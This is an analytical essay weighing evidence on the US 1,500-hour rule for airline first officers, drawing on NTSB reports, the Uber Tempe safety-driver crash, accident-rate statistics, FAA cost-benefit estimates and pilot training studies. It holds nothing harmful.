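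The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety* (2010) contains the transcript of a hearing held on 25 February, three weeks after the NTSB adopted the report. Senator Byron Dorgan asked the NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, whether allowing first officers to fly without an ATP certificate had played a role in any accident the agency had investigated. Hersman replied that the NTSB studies events in which things went wrong, so "we don't always have a control group about what went right". She said the agency had seen accidents involving pilots with very many hours and others involving pilots with few. It had no recommendation on the right number of hours, and no data linking the hours required for a certificate to accidents.

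She said that the NTSB's investigations and studies had found a correlation between failing practical flight tests and later accidents. In 2005, however, the FAA had told the NTSB that multiple test failures did not correlate with pilots' accident records. Neither statement came with figures, so we can't tell from them whether failed tests are a good way to screen pilots. The two agencies disagreed even about using test failures, the most obvious alternative to counting hours.

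Hersman reported a lack of evidence about hours, but in written answers after the hearing she included "low levels of pilot experience" among the problems the investigation had revealed at Colgan. The Senate Commerce Committee record therefore supports neither a 1,500-hour threshold nor the view that experience is irrelevant.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with one safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber was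 relying on the safety driver to intervene in such cases. The driver had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The driver had completed Uber's training and driven the same test route dozens of times. Uber banned using a phone at the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the decline in attention that can occur when a system seems reliable.

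A longer course on how the software fails would have done little to help a driver who was not watching the road. More hours of the same uneventful work might have made her less attentive. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive drivers before they test on public roads. Here too, it did not ask for a minimum amount of experience. Uber later put a second person back in its cars and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Unlike a qualification requirement, which applies mainly before an overseer's first shift, these measures apply throughout every shift.

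### What accident reports can establish

Crash investigations are good at showing how a failure unfolded. Investigators needed the recorders to learn that the Buffalo pilots had 18 seconds to see the bar, and that the captain pulled back on the control column when he should have pushed it forward. An instructor can turn that sequence into an exercise and test whether other pilots handle it better.

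The same reports cannot show how often qualified overseers prevent accidents, because investigators seldom examine flights that end safely. The NTSB cites its own 1994 study of 37 major accidents involving flight crews, which found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of them. That figure alone does not show that poor monitoring makes crashes more likely, because it may be just as common on uneventful flights.

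Without that comparison, a useful qualification can also look useless. Suppose 95% of overseers are qualified and have an accident in one of every 1,000 emergencies, while the unqualified 5% have one in every 100. Out of 100,000 emergencies spread evenly among them, the qualified overseers face 95,000 and have 95 accidents, and the unqualified face 5,000 and have 50. About two-thirds of the accidents would involve a qualified overseer, even though qualification cuts the risk by nine-tenths. Similarly, the law already required every airline captain, including the one on the Colgan flight, to have 1,500 hours, so any US airline crash at the time would have involved at least one pilot who met that standard.

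Defenders of an experience requirement can also argue that experience helps in ways no report can record. A seasoned first officer might have questioned the 118-knot figure or suggested slowing down earlier, in which case the flight would have landed and nobody would have written about it. Even the Buffalo crew caught some problems, which the public knows about only because the aircraft later crashed. The first officer noticed from the aircraft's logbook that an earlier crew had skipped a daily check of the ice protection system, and the captain broke off a conversation to point out crossing traffic.

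This is a sound objection to treating the Colgan case as proof that hours don't matter. However, it doesn't justify requiring 1,500 hours rather than 800 or 3,000, and harmful effects of experience, such as growing complacency, could go unrecorded in the same way. In *My Testimony Today Before the Senate Subcommittee on Aviation Operations*, Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River, said that public safety requires every newly hired pilot to have 1,500 hours. His view deserves weight as expert judgement, but it is not a measurement of how hours affect safety.

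If experience prevents accidents in ways that go unrecorded, its effects should still appear on routine flights, where more experienced crews would make fewer mistakes or correct more of them. Airlines already run audits in which observers record how crews perform on these flights. The NTSB cites audit data showing that pilots who deliberately departed from standard procedures were three times as likely to make other kinds of error. Researchers could use the same observations to compare pilots with different numbers of flight hours, which would provide the control group that Hersman said the NTSB lacked.

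## Accident counts before and after the 1,500-hour rule

Crash reports lack a comparison group, but yearly accident counts provide a rough one by showing how US airlines fared before and after the rule. In *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, published by the pilots' union ALPA, Perkinson (2026) reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents during the 20 years before the rule, and a 99.8% fall in the fatality rate from 2010 to 2024. Perkinson concludes that the rule has saved lives.

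The regional airlines' record strengthens the case. The NTSB's *Accidents Involving Passenger Fatalities* lists five accidents that killed passengers on US airlines between 2002 and 2009, all involving regional or other small carriers. Regional airlines were also the ones that commonly hired first officers with few hours. After the Buffalo crash in February 2009, no passenger died in an accident on a US regional airline for more than ten years. A rule that kept out inexperienced first officers would produce much the same pattern if they had been causing crashes.

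### Which deaths the count includes

ALPA's total is, if anything, low. The NTSB lists 1,258 passenger deaths from 1990 to 2009, excluding those on the four aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001. From 2010 to 2024, accidents on US airlines killed two passengers, one in 2018 when an engine on a Southwest Airlines jet broke apart and one in 2019 when a turboprop overran a runway in Alaska. A drop from 1,100 deaths to two is a fall of 99.8%, which is probably how ALPA reached its figure.

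Deaths are an erratic measure of safety, however, because a few large crashes dominate the total. The crash of an American Airlines jet in New York in November 2001 caused a fifth of the 1,258 deaths. About 89% of the deaths happened before 2002, more than 11 years before the rule took effect.

On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three on the helicopter. Including the jet's 60 passengers makes the fall in passenger deaths per year since 2009 considerably smaller, at about 94%. The NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA, which had allowed a helicopter route to run close to a runway's approach path and had not acted on signs of danger. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet lost an engine during takeoff from Louisville, killing its three pilots and at least 11 people on the ground. Investigators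 found fatigue cracks in the engine's mounting.

Perkinson acknowledges two accidents in 2025 but argues that the difference between the periods remains substantial. Those accidents involved a badly placed helicopter route and a cracked engine mount, and blaming the hours rule for them would be unfair. The same standard has to apply to the earlier period. Rudder faults, a fuel tank explosion, a cargo hold fire and a failed tail mechanism caused five of the crashes on the NTSB's list. These five crashes killed 547 passengers, or 43% of the total. A more experienced first officer would hardly have prevented them, so the absence of such crashes since then is not evidence that the rule improved safety.

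The crashes that prompted the rule are also weaker evidence about hours than they seem. Perkinson names four: a Pinnacle Airlines flight without passengers and a Corporate Airlines flight in 2004, a Comair flight in 2006, and the Colgan flight near Buffalo. Only the Pinnacle first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours, and the other three first officers each had more than 2,000.

Members of the FAA's advisory committee raised the same problem while the agency was drafting the rule. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of their dissent, they said no study had linked first officers' experience to recent regional accidents. The captain was flying in five of the latest 14 such accidents. In the other nine, the first officer was flying and had an ATP certificate, more than 2,000 hours, or both. This is useful evidence about who was at the controls, but it doesn't cover how well the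 first officer monitored the captain in the five accidents where the captain was flying.

Counting only passengers also leaves out one of the most relevant accidents since 2013. In February 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet dived into a bay in Texas, killing all three people aboard. The NTSB found that the first officer had become disoriented after someone accidentally switched the automation into a different mode, and had pushed the nose down. He had about 5,000 flight hours, more than three times the rule's minimum. He also had a history of failing training and checks, and had not disclosed some of those failures to the airline. His test results, like those of the Colgan captain, were a better warning than his flight hours.

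### The FAA's own estimate

In 2013 the FAA had to estimate the reform's benefits before it had any results. Its accident investigation office searched the airline accidents of fiscal years 2001 to 2010 and identified 31 that the new requirements, taken together, might have prevented. It scored each accident by how much the requirements would have reduced its likelihood, with a maximum of 0.9 on the grounds that no measure removes all risk. Most scores were low or low to moderate. FAA economists then put a value on preventing similar accidents, starting at $8.86 million per life.

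Only seven of the 31 accidents involved a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours. The office attributed those seven to problems that the new training course and the type rating would address. In its cost-benefit table, the FAA therefore listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for the requirement that first officers hold an ATP certificate. According to an estimate from the proposal stage, the benefit would have been $23 million even if that requirement had received all the credit for preventing the accidents with low-hour first officers.

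| Part of the reform | Cost over 20 years | Expected safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ATP certificate for first officers | $6,374 million | None identified; $23 million at most |
| Lower hours or age for some applicants | Saves $2,309 million | Not estimated separately |
| New course and type rating | $313 million | $577 million |

Almost all of the first cost comes from the 1,500 hours, since the tests account for only about $30 million. Subtracting the savings from the restricted certificate leaves about $4.1 billion. At the FAA's values, and ignoring injuries and damaged aircraft, the requirement would have to prevent roughly 400 deaths in 20 years to justify that cost, equivalent to one Buffalo crash every two and a half years.

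The course and type rating did much better, with expected benefits of $576.8 million and costs of $312.7 million. But almost half of the expected benefit came from charter and commuter operators, many of whose captains also had to take the course. For airlines alone, after discounting future amounts at 7% a year, the FAA expected benefits of $127.5 million and costs of $124.6 million. Slightly lower scores for a few accidents would have erased that difference. The figures support spending on training over spending on hours, but they are forecasts based on judgement and don't measure what the course achieved.

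Three of the 31 accidents are evidence that experience matters. The FAA gave them "high" scores, meaning it estimated that the reform would have made each about 75% less likely. In all three, the crew's performance largely explained the accident, and neither pilot met the new minimum for their job. The investigation office concluded that more experience would have affected the outcome. The Buffalo crash was different because both pilots had probably already met the new hours minimums. The three accidents can't show whether the first officer's minimum of 1,500 total hours or the captain's minimum of 1,000 hours in airline work mattered.

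The trade group Airlines for America wanted the FAA to discard the 24 accidents in which the first officer already had more than 1,500 hours. The FAA refused, because the reform also changed training and the requirements for captains. That is a reasonable answer for the reform as a whole, but little of the accident evidence concerned first officers' hours.

Even so, the FAA's finding does not prove that hours have no effect. Seven out of 31 is 23%, which has to be compared with the share of all first officers who had fewer than 1,500 hours. The FAA's data allow a rough upper limit on that share. The agency counted about 20,600 pilots at regional airlines and 57,700 at major and cargo airlines, and estimated that 85% of regional first officers and 15% of the others lacked an ATP certificate. If half the pilots in each group were first officers, about a third of all first officers lacked one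 in 2010. That third is an upper limit because it includes everyone below 1,500 hours as well as people like the Colgan first officer, who had the hours but not the certificate. Low-hour first officers could therefore have had more or less than their share of the accidents.

### Safety was improving before the rule

The long-term record gives a better idea of what might have happened without the rule. Combining *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1975-1996* with the NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1992 through 2011* gives the following counts for scheduled US airlines, leaving out hijackings and sabotage:

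| Period | Fatal accidents | Flight hours (millions) | Fatal accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | 16 | 29.5 | 0.54 |
| 1980–1989 | 30 | 83.7 | 0.36 |
| 1990–1999 | 28 | 132.1 | 0.21 |
| 2000–2009 | 13 | 178.5 | 0.07 |

The accident rate fell by about two-thirds between the 1990s and the 2000s, while airlines could still hire first officers with 250 hours. The improvement was probably larger than that, because from March 1997 the counts also included commuter aircraft with ten or more seats, which had a worse record. Scheduled airlines had no fatal accidents in 2002, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2011. Claims Journal (2013) reported that 2012 was the third such year in a row, so the run began in 2010, well before the 1,500-hour rule took effect in August 2013.

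Airlines may have started hiring more experienced pilots as soon as Congress passed the law in 2010, in which case the rule would deserve some credit for those years. There was no shortage of such pilots. ALPA told the FAA that thousands of qualified pilots were on furlough (laid off with a right to return). But airlines could therefore have hired experienced pilots in those years even without the rule.

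Other safety measures arrived at about the same time. Perkinson notes that the 2010 Act also led to better pilot records, training in recovering from upsets, stronger limits on flying and duty time, and safety management systems, formal programmes for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Passenger airlines had to follow the new duty limits from January 2014, have a safety management system by March 2018, and train pilots in full stalls and upset recovery by March 2019. In its comparison, ALPA credits the hours rule with any effect these measures had. Cargo airlines had to follow the hours rule but not the new duty limits, which might help researchers separate the two effects, but cargo airlines have had too few accidents to compare.

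The timing of the law could also exaggerate its effect. Congress acted after an unusually bad run for regional airlines, and such a run tends to be followed by a better one even if nothing changes. A count that starts just after the crash that provoked the law will therefore tend to make the law look effective.

Counting accidents of all kinds gives larger numbers. Scheduled airlines had about 0.16 accidents per 100,000 flight hours in both 2010 and 2011. The Flight Safety Foundation (2017) gives rates of 0.18 for 2014 and 0.167 for 2015 across all airline operations, including charters. The rate did not fall when the rule came in. However, most accidents are much less serious than a crash. In Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), turbulence was the most common type of airliner accident worldwide, and turbulence that breaks a flight attendant's ankle counts as one accident,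 the same as a crash. The first officer's experience probably has little effect on most of these events, so the flat rate is only weak evidence against the rule.

### How much chance could explain

The NTSB's list contains 15 accidents with passenger deaths in the 1990s and seven in the 2000s, again not counting the hijackings. That is a decline of about 7.3% a year. If that decline had continued, US airlines would have had about 2.7 such accidents between August 2013 and December 2024. They had two, the engine failure in 2018 and the runway overrun in 2019.

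If accidents happen independently of one another and λ is the number expected over a period, the chance of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The answer depends heavily on what would have happened without the rule:

| Assumption for August 2013 to December 2024 | Accidents expected | Chance of two or fewer | Chance of exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement on the 2000s | 8.0 | 1.4% | 1.1% |
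| Earlier decline continues at half its pace | 4.7 | 16% | 10% |
| Earlier decline continues | 2.7 | 49% | 24% |
| Earlier decline continues and the rule halves the remaining risk | 1.35 | 84% | 24% |

The record looks remarkable only on the assumption that safety had stopped improving, which was already doubtful before the rule took effect. Airlines had no accidents with passenger deaths between the Buffalo crash and August 2013. At the average rate of the 2000s, they would have had about three, and the chance of having none was about 4%.

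The two bottom rows show that accident counts reveal little about the rule's effect. The chance of exactly two fatal accidents was 24% whether the rule did nothing or halved the risk. The count therefore can't be used to distinguish between these cases, even though halving the risk would be an extraordinary success for a single measure. Even zero accidents would not have been conclusive, because there was a 7% chance of that from the earlier decline alone.

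Any conclusion from these counts would be fragile, as adding 2025 shows. The collision near Washington raises the count to three, and the earlier decline predicts 2.9 for the same period. A count of three is about twice as likely if the rule had no effect as if it halved the risk. But the collision reflects where the FAA let helicopters fly, so it shouldn't change anyone's view of the hours requirement for first officers.

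The estimate of the trend is uncertain because it is based on only 22 accidents. Airlines also flew more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so the risk per flight fell faster than the number of accidents did. Projecting that steeper decline forward gives an even lower expected number of accidents after 2013, and the sharp drop in flying during the pandemic in 2020 lowers it further. However, the easiest improvements may have come first, in which case the decline would have slowed without new measures.

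A better reply from the rule's defenders is that safety trends do not continue by themselves. Regulators, manufacturers and airlines produced the earlier decline by fixing one problem after another, and the 1,500-hour rule may be one of the fixes that kept it going. Extrapolating from the earlier trend cannot rule this out. But the same could be true of the duty limits, the stall training, the safety management systems and improvements in the aircraft. Accident counts are not enough to determine how much the rule or any of these other changes contributed.

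The FAA said in 2013 that it might use later safety outcomes to review the relation between flight hours and training. Waiting for more data is unlikely to help much, because if the earlier decline continues, there should be only about 1.5 accidents with passenger deaths in the whole of the 2020s.

### Europe without an hours minimum

A comparison with Europe avoids some of these problems, because European airlines use similar aircraft but the EU sets no 1,500-hour minimum for first officers. A newly hired first officer there may have only about 200 hours. Some hold a multi-crew pilot licence, which involves doing much of their flying in simulators as part of a two-person crew. The FAA asked in its proposal whether it should consider a similar licence. IATA, the airlines' trade body, replied that pilots who trained this way were proficient and safe, while Embry-Riddle, a US aviation university,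 said there was too little performance data. The FAA agreed that the data were limited and made no commitment.

Two crashes account for nearly all the passenger deaths on EU airlines between August 2013 and the end of 2024. In July 2014 a jet from the Spanish airline Swiftair crashed in Mali, killing 116 people. Investigators found that ice had probably blocked sensors in the engines, which led the automatic throttle to hold the power too low. The autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain altitude, and the crew did not react in time to prevent a stall. The Buffalo crew had lost speed in much the same way. Both Swiftair pilots had thousands of flight hours, so the US minimum would not have disqualified either.

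In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. He had fewer than 1,000 hours and could not have held the same job in the United States unless he had qualified for a restricted certificate. But more flying experience would not have treated his mental illness, so the crash is not evidence for requiring more of it. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* include intentional acts in accident counts but exclude them from accident rates, and a comparison of pilot skill should exclude them too.

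Europe's record over these years looks much worse than the US record when measured by deaths, but similar when measured by the number of fatal accidents on passenger airlines. Neither region had enough accidents to reveal a moderate difference in risk. Even rates that include non-fatal accidents can swing widely from year to year. IATA (2025) reports that the rate in the Commonwealth of Independent States, which covers Russia and several of its neighbours, fell from 1.05 accidents per million flights in 2023 to zero in 2024, compared with a five-year average of 2.49.

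Flying has also become safer in places where the US rule does not apply. IATA recorded a fatality risk of zero in the Middle East and North Africa from 2019 to 2024. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports a worldwide average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over the latest five years, compared with one per 3.5 million a decade earlier. The rate therefore fell by about 38%, and most of those flights were outside the United States.

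European airlines let pilots with 200 hours fly as first officers, but many select candidates before training starts, train them in a structured course aimed at airline flying, and supervise them closely once they begin carrying passengers. Their record suggests that airlines can operate safely with low-hour first officers trained this way, but it doesn't show what would happen if US regulators dropped the hours minimum without replacing it.

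## How pilots with different backgrounds perform in training and in flight

Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether first officers with more flight hours are safer. But every new airline pilot must complete the airline's own training, and not all of them do. Four surveys known as the Pilot Source Studies, mostly by researchers at US universities that teach aviation, used training records to compare how pilots with different backgrounds performed.

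A recruit at a regional airline first studies company procedures and aircraft systems in the classroom. The recruit then practises manoeuvres and emergencies in a simulator, completes a full simulated flight, and finally carries passengers for at least 25 hours, supervised by an experienced captain. The researchers recorded whether each pilot completed this programme and how many extra sessions the pilot needed, such as a repeated test or an additional lesson. They also checked whether the supervised flying ran much longer than the airline's average, where the airline kept those figures.

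| Survey | When the pilots were hired | Records | Airlines | Completed training, of those who finished or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2005–2009 | 2,187 | 6 | 94% |
| 2012 | 2005–2011 | 4,024 | 7 | About 93% |
| 2015 | August 2013–2015 | 6,734 | 19 | 84% |
| 2018 | 2015–2018 | 9,776 | 5 | 89% |

### Flight hours and success in training

For the first survey, *Pilot Source Study* (Smith, NewMyer and colleagues, 2010) analysed 2,156 records after removing duplicates and blanks. Pilots with 501 to 1,000 flight hours did best. Of these, 3.4% failed to complete training, compared with 4.4% of pilots with fewer than 500 hours and 7.9% of those with more than 1,500, according to *So you want to be an airline pilot?*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA.

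The 2012 survey partly contradicted this. Pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed more extra sessions than others, and those with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did best. *The 2012 Pilot Source Study (Phase III)* (Smith, Herchko and colleagues, 2013) describes its results on total hours as inconclusive. Differences between airlines may explain why the surveys disagree. Pilots in the 2010 survey averaged 0.95 extra sessions each, and the combined figures for both surveys imply an average of only about 0.3 in 2012. Because the pilots in both surveys were hired in much the same years, a gap that large probably reflects how the airlines trained pilots and kept records more than how well the pilots flew.

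*Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) covered nearly every pilot whom US regional airlines hired in the first two years of the 1,500-hour rule. Its tables imply that about 7% of recruits with up to 1,500 hours failed to complete training, compared with 18% of those with 1,501 to 4,500 hours and 25% of those with more. The table below compares the number of pilots in each group who failed to complete training with the number expected if that background had made no difference.

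| Background (2015 survey) | Expected to fail | Failed | Effect size, completion | Effect size, extra sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated within the past four years | 165 | 65 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Up to 1,500 flight hours | 231 | 104 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree | 563 | 443 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Degree from an accredited flight programme | 210 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Flight instructor certificate | 711 | 623 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
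| Military pilot | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The effect size is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how closely a background and an outcome go together. For a yes-or-no outcome such as completion it is

V = √(χ² / n),

where n is the number of pilots and χ² measures how far the actual results depart from the expected ones. For hours, √(160.8 / 5,465) is about 0.17. Squaring V gives the share of the variation in completion that goes with the background, which here is only 3%. Knowing a recruit's hours is therefore little help in predicting whether that person will finish, even though the average failure rates of the groups are far apart. Most recruits pass whatever their hours.

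*Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) showed a similar pattern. In it, 96% of pilots with 750 to 999 hours completed training, as did 94% of those with 1,000 to 1,500, compared with 89% overall. The four surveys differ on which pilots below 1,500 hours did best, but pilots above 1,500 hours did not do best in initial training in any of them.

### Degrees, instructing and military service

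Results for other backgrounds vary more. Flight instructors were more likely than other pilots to complete training in 2010 (5% failed to finish, against 8% of the others) and in 2015 (about 14% against 24%). In 2012, however, having an instructor's certificate made no significant difference to the number of extra sessions pilots needed. Graduates of accredited flight programmes needed fewer extra sessions in 2010, 2015 and 2018, but not in 2012. Former military pilots needed fewer extra sessions in the last two surveys but were no more likely to complete training.

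In 2015 about 13% of pilots with a bachelor's degree failed to finish training, compared with 22% of those who had only a high school diploma. In 2018, however, only 70% of pilots with doctorates completed training, compared with 91% of those with bachelor's degrees. Older recruits did worse in general, and people with doctorates may often have come to airline flying late, after another career, so the extra study itself is unlikely to be the cause.

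### Experience on real flights

More experienced pilots did slightly better in supervised flying, the last part of the programme, when recruits carry passengers. In the 2015 survey, Smith and colleagues counted this stage as extended if it lasted more than one standard deviation longer than the airline's average. Pilots who needed extended supervision had an average of 2,696 hours when hired, compared with 2,914 for the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers grouped pilots into 1,500-hour bands.

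The kind of flying mattered more. Among recruits who had worked mainly at airlines, 81 needed extended supervision, compared with the 150 expected if previous work made no difference. Among those who had worked mainly as instructors, 279 needed it, compared with an expected 211. Pilots who needed extended supervision had also spent more hours teaching, an average of 1,104 compared with 917 for the other pilots. An instructor in a light aircraft watches a student, while an airline first officer works with a captain in a much faster aircraft. These results fit the possibility that people with more hours in a different setting learn a new job more slowly, though teaching hours accounted for less than 1% of the variation in supervised flying.

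The 2018 survey found no significant link between total hours and extended supervision, but it did find a link with failed flight tests, a measure the NTSB and the FAA disagreed about using as an alternative to counting hours. The more FAA tests pilots reported failing before they were hired, the longer their supervised flying lasted, and the increase was statistically significant for each additional failure, up to three or more. Failed tests barely predicted who would complete training, though, and about 90% of pilots did so whether they reported zero, one or two failures. A quarter of the records lacked data on failed tests, and pilots may have left out failures, as the Colgan captain did.

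### Why results got worse after 2013

Recruits did worse in training after the rule took effect. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Pilot Source Study 2015*, compared pilots from the first two surveys with those hired from August 2013 onward. Average flight hours nearly doubled, from 1,597 to 3,071, but the share who completed training fell from 93% to 84%, and the average number of extra sessions rose from 0.52 to 1.20. The researchers estimated that the additional failures cost regional airlines about $21 million. They concluded that the extra time spent building up hours had not improved pilots' performance.

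The rise in extra sessions is weak evidence, because the average already differed threefold between the two surveys before the rule. Airlines also changed their programmes, and some lengthened the standard course for everyone, which would hide some of the extra training that recruits needed after 2013. The fall in completion is harder to attribute to record-keeping, since the 2010 and 2012 surveys had almost the same completion rate.

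But the fall in completion after the rule does not mean that more hours made pilots worse. Smith and colleagues also report a positive correlation between hours and extra sessions, but it seems to come mostly from combining the two periods, because both hours and extra sessions rose after 2013. Before the rule, pilots who needed no extra sessions had more hours than those who did (1,647 versus 1,439). Afterwards, they had slightly fewer (2,896 versus 3,103).

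A smaller comparison makes it easier to separate hours from other changes. Shane (2015), in *The Impact of the First Officer Qualification Ruling*, compared 232 pilots whom one regional airline hired between 2005 and 2008 with 184 whom it hired between August 2013 and November 2014. Some of the second group were still in training, so the totals vary:

| Pilots at one airline | Hired before the rule | Hired after |
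|---|---|---|
| Needed extra training, all | 21 of 232 (9%) | 56 of 172 (33%) |
| Needed extra training, 1,500 hours or more | 8 of 103 (8%) | 53 of 151 (35%) |
| Needed extra training, under 1,500 hours | 13 of 129 (10%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Completed training, all | 223 of 232 (96%) | 140 of 155 (90%) |

Before the rule, pilots above and below 1,500 hours needed extra training about equally often. Pilots above 1,500 hours were more than four times as likely to need it after the rule as before. The new minimum cannot explain this increase, because these pilots would have met it in both periods. Something else must have changed, such as the applicants, the training or the way the airline recorded it. Shane found no significant change among pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours, but the later group included only 21 of them, so the comparison could easily have missed a change.

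A smaller pool of applicants is a plausible explanation. Bjerke, Smith and colleagues (2016) note in *Pilot Source Study 2015* that regional airlines could be selective before the law, when anyone with a commercial certificate could apply. Afterwards, they offered signing bonuses and raised pay to fill their classes. The proportion of recruits with more than 3,000 hours rose from 9% to 31%, and the new recruits included former lawyers, estate agents and small business owners. If the rule reduced the number of good candidates, it may have lowered the average quality of recruits without making any individual pilot worse. Larger airlines also put pressure on hiring by recruiting from the regional ones to replace retiring pilots.

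### How hiring can hide the value of experience

The surveys include only people whom airlines hired, which can make experience look useless or even harmful when it helps. Suppose that a fifth of applicants are strong and the rest are average, both among those with few flight hours and among those with many. Having many hours rather than few raises the training completion rate from 96% to 98% for strong applicants and from 80% to 88% for average ones. If an airline hires every applicant with many hours but only the strong applicants with few, 90% of its high-hour recruits will complete training, compared with 96% of its low-hour recruits.

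Something like this certainly happened after 2013, because the law did part of the selecting. Almost the only way to become a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours was through military flying or an approved degree, by way of the restricted ATP. In the 2015 survey, 95% of recruits who took the degree route completed training, compared with 81% of those with a full ATP certificate. A comparison among full ATP holders alone removes the effect of these routes. Of those, 88% with about 1,500 hours completed training, 84% with 1,501 to 3,000, and 76% with more. The decline is smaller but still there. (Smith and colleagues multiply such percentages together and so report much lower chances of completion, but each is already the completion rate of its own group.)

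Age and time away from study probably explain much of the remaining difference. In the 2018 survey, 95% of pilots who joined within five years of graduating completed training, compared with 81% of those who joined after 16 to 20 years and 56% of those who joined after 31 to 35 years. When Smith and colleagues analysed several characteristics together, being under 35 was the strongest predictor of completion, followed by time since graduation and then having about 1,500 hours or fewer. Older pilots have usually had longer to accumulate hours, and some had left flying and come back. A fair test of the hours minimum would compare pilots of the same age who took the same route and had flown equally recently, but the surveys report no such comparison.

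The figures for hours are also rough. Pilots reported their own totals, sometimes months or years before they joined, and some gave estimates. Airlines checked logbooks to confirm that recruits were eligible, but only one of the five in the 2018 survey gave researchers the verified totals. The category "failed to complete" is also broad. Of the 926 pilots who left training in that survey, the airlines recorded poor performance as the reason for only half. Some of the others resigned, perhaps to avoid dismissal or because they had a better offer, which an experienced pilot is more likely to receive.

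The pilots hired before 2013 are better evidence on low-hour recruits because the law did not yet restrict how they could enter. More than 95% of those in the 2010 survey with fewer than 500 hours completed training. Carefully chosen pilots can evidently learn an airline's procedures without first flying 1,500 hours, but airlines still selected whom to hire, and it is unknown how the applicants they rejected would have done.

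### Who ran the surveys

The researchers' institutions had a stake in the results. The Aviation Accreditation Board International (AABI), which accredits university aviation programmes, commissioned the 2010 survey with the University Aviation Association to answer an FAA question about whether graduates of accredited programmes were better prepared. Most of the researchers worked at universities that train pilots, including Embry-Riddle, North Dakota and Purdue. The researchers found that graduates of accredited programmes did well, and in 2017 Smith and colleagues recommended that these graduates should need only 750 hours, the same as military pilots, a change that would make the universities' degrees more valuable.

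The 2015 and 2018 surveys were funded differently. Guy Smith, who led the project, told a Senate committee in written answers that two universities and five major airlines had paid for the 2015 work and that the researchers had received no salary for it (Smith, 2017, *Questions for the Record*). He added that no money came from AABI, regional airlines or their trade association. The sponsors of the 2018 survey included an AABI committee, the Regional Airline Association and two of the five airlines in the sample. Regional airlines would benefit from a lower minimum because they would have more pilots to choose from.

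These interests are a reason to treat the recommendations with caution, but the data still have value. Airline instructors, not the researchers, decided who passed, before anyone collected the records. The first two surveys relied on airlines that were willing to take part, but the 2015 survey included almost the whole industry, which left little room for choosing favourable airlines. The researchers also published results that did not suit their sponsors, such as the 2012 finding that an accredited degree had no significant effect on extra sessions.

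Some conclusions in these studies go further than the results. Smith and colleagues write that pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours performed better in all three surveys up to 2015, but they don't mention that the 2012 paper reported its findings on hours as inconclusive. They also infer that the rule failed to make passengers safer, although none of the surveys measured safety.

Passing a course is different from overseeing a flight well. Recent graduates are used to classrooms and exams, which may help them in training but not much in an emergency. Recruits also know that an instructor is about to test them, whereas the stall warning near Buffalo surprised the Colgan captain. Smith himself told the committee that the surveys had studied only flight records and performance in training, not "experience" or "competence" in the full sense.

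### Watching crews on ordinary flights

Observing pilots at work comes closer to measuring the quality of oversight. *Flight Hours and Flight Crew Performance in Commercial Aviation*, a 2012 paper by Melanie Todd and Matthew Thomas of the University of South Australia, used an airline audit to do this. Such audits could supply the comparison group that crash investigations lack. According to *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012), written for the Flight Safety Foundation, trained observers sat in the cockpit on 287 short-haul jet flights at an Australian airline over six weeks and recorded 845 threats, such as bad weather, and 811 crew errors.

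Todd and Thomas classed first officers with up to 1,500 hours as low-hour, and 17% of first officers were in that group. They set the line for captains at 5,000 hours, and 15% fell below it. At 1,000 feet and again at 500 feet, the observers checked whether the pilot flying had the aircraft at the right speed, on the right path and correctly set up for landing. They also rated each crew from 1 to 4 on 16 aspects of teamwork and judgement in each phase of the flight.

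Low-hour and high-hour pilots did not differ significantly in how well they flew the approach or dealt with threats and errors. Low-hour first officers left the autopilot on longer, switching it off at an average of 655 feet, compared with 1,168 feet for high-hour first officers. They may have relied on it because they were less skilled at flying by hand, or they may have sensibly used it to free their attention for other tasks. Todd and Thomas also suggest that the experienced first officers may have wanted practice at flying by hand before becoming captains.

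Teamwork differed in two ways. Crews of two low-hour pilots scored lowest for cooperation. Crews that paired a high-hour captain with a low-hour first officer scored poorly for monitoring and cross-checking, the part of the job closest to an AI overseer's. The first officers may not yet have known normal operations well enough to spot departures from them, or the captains may have been watching their inexperienced colleagues and paying less attention to the aircraft.

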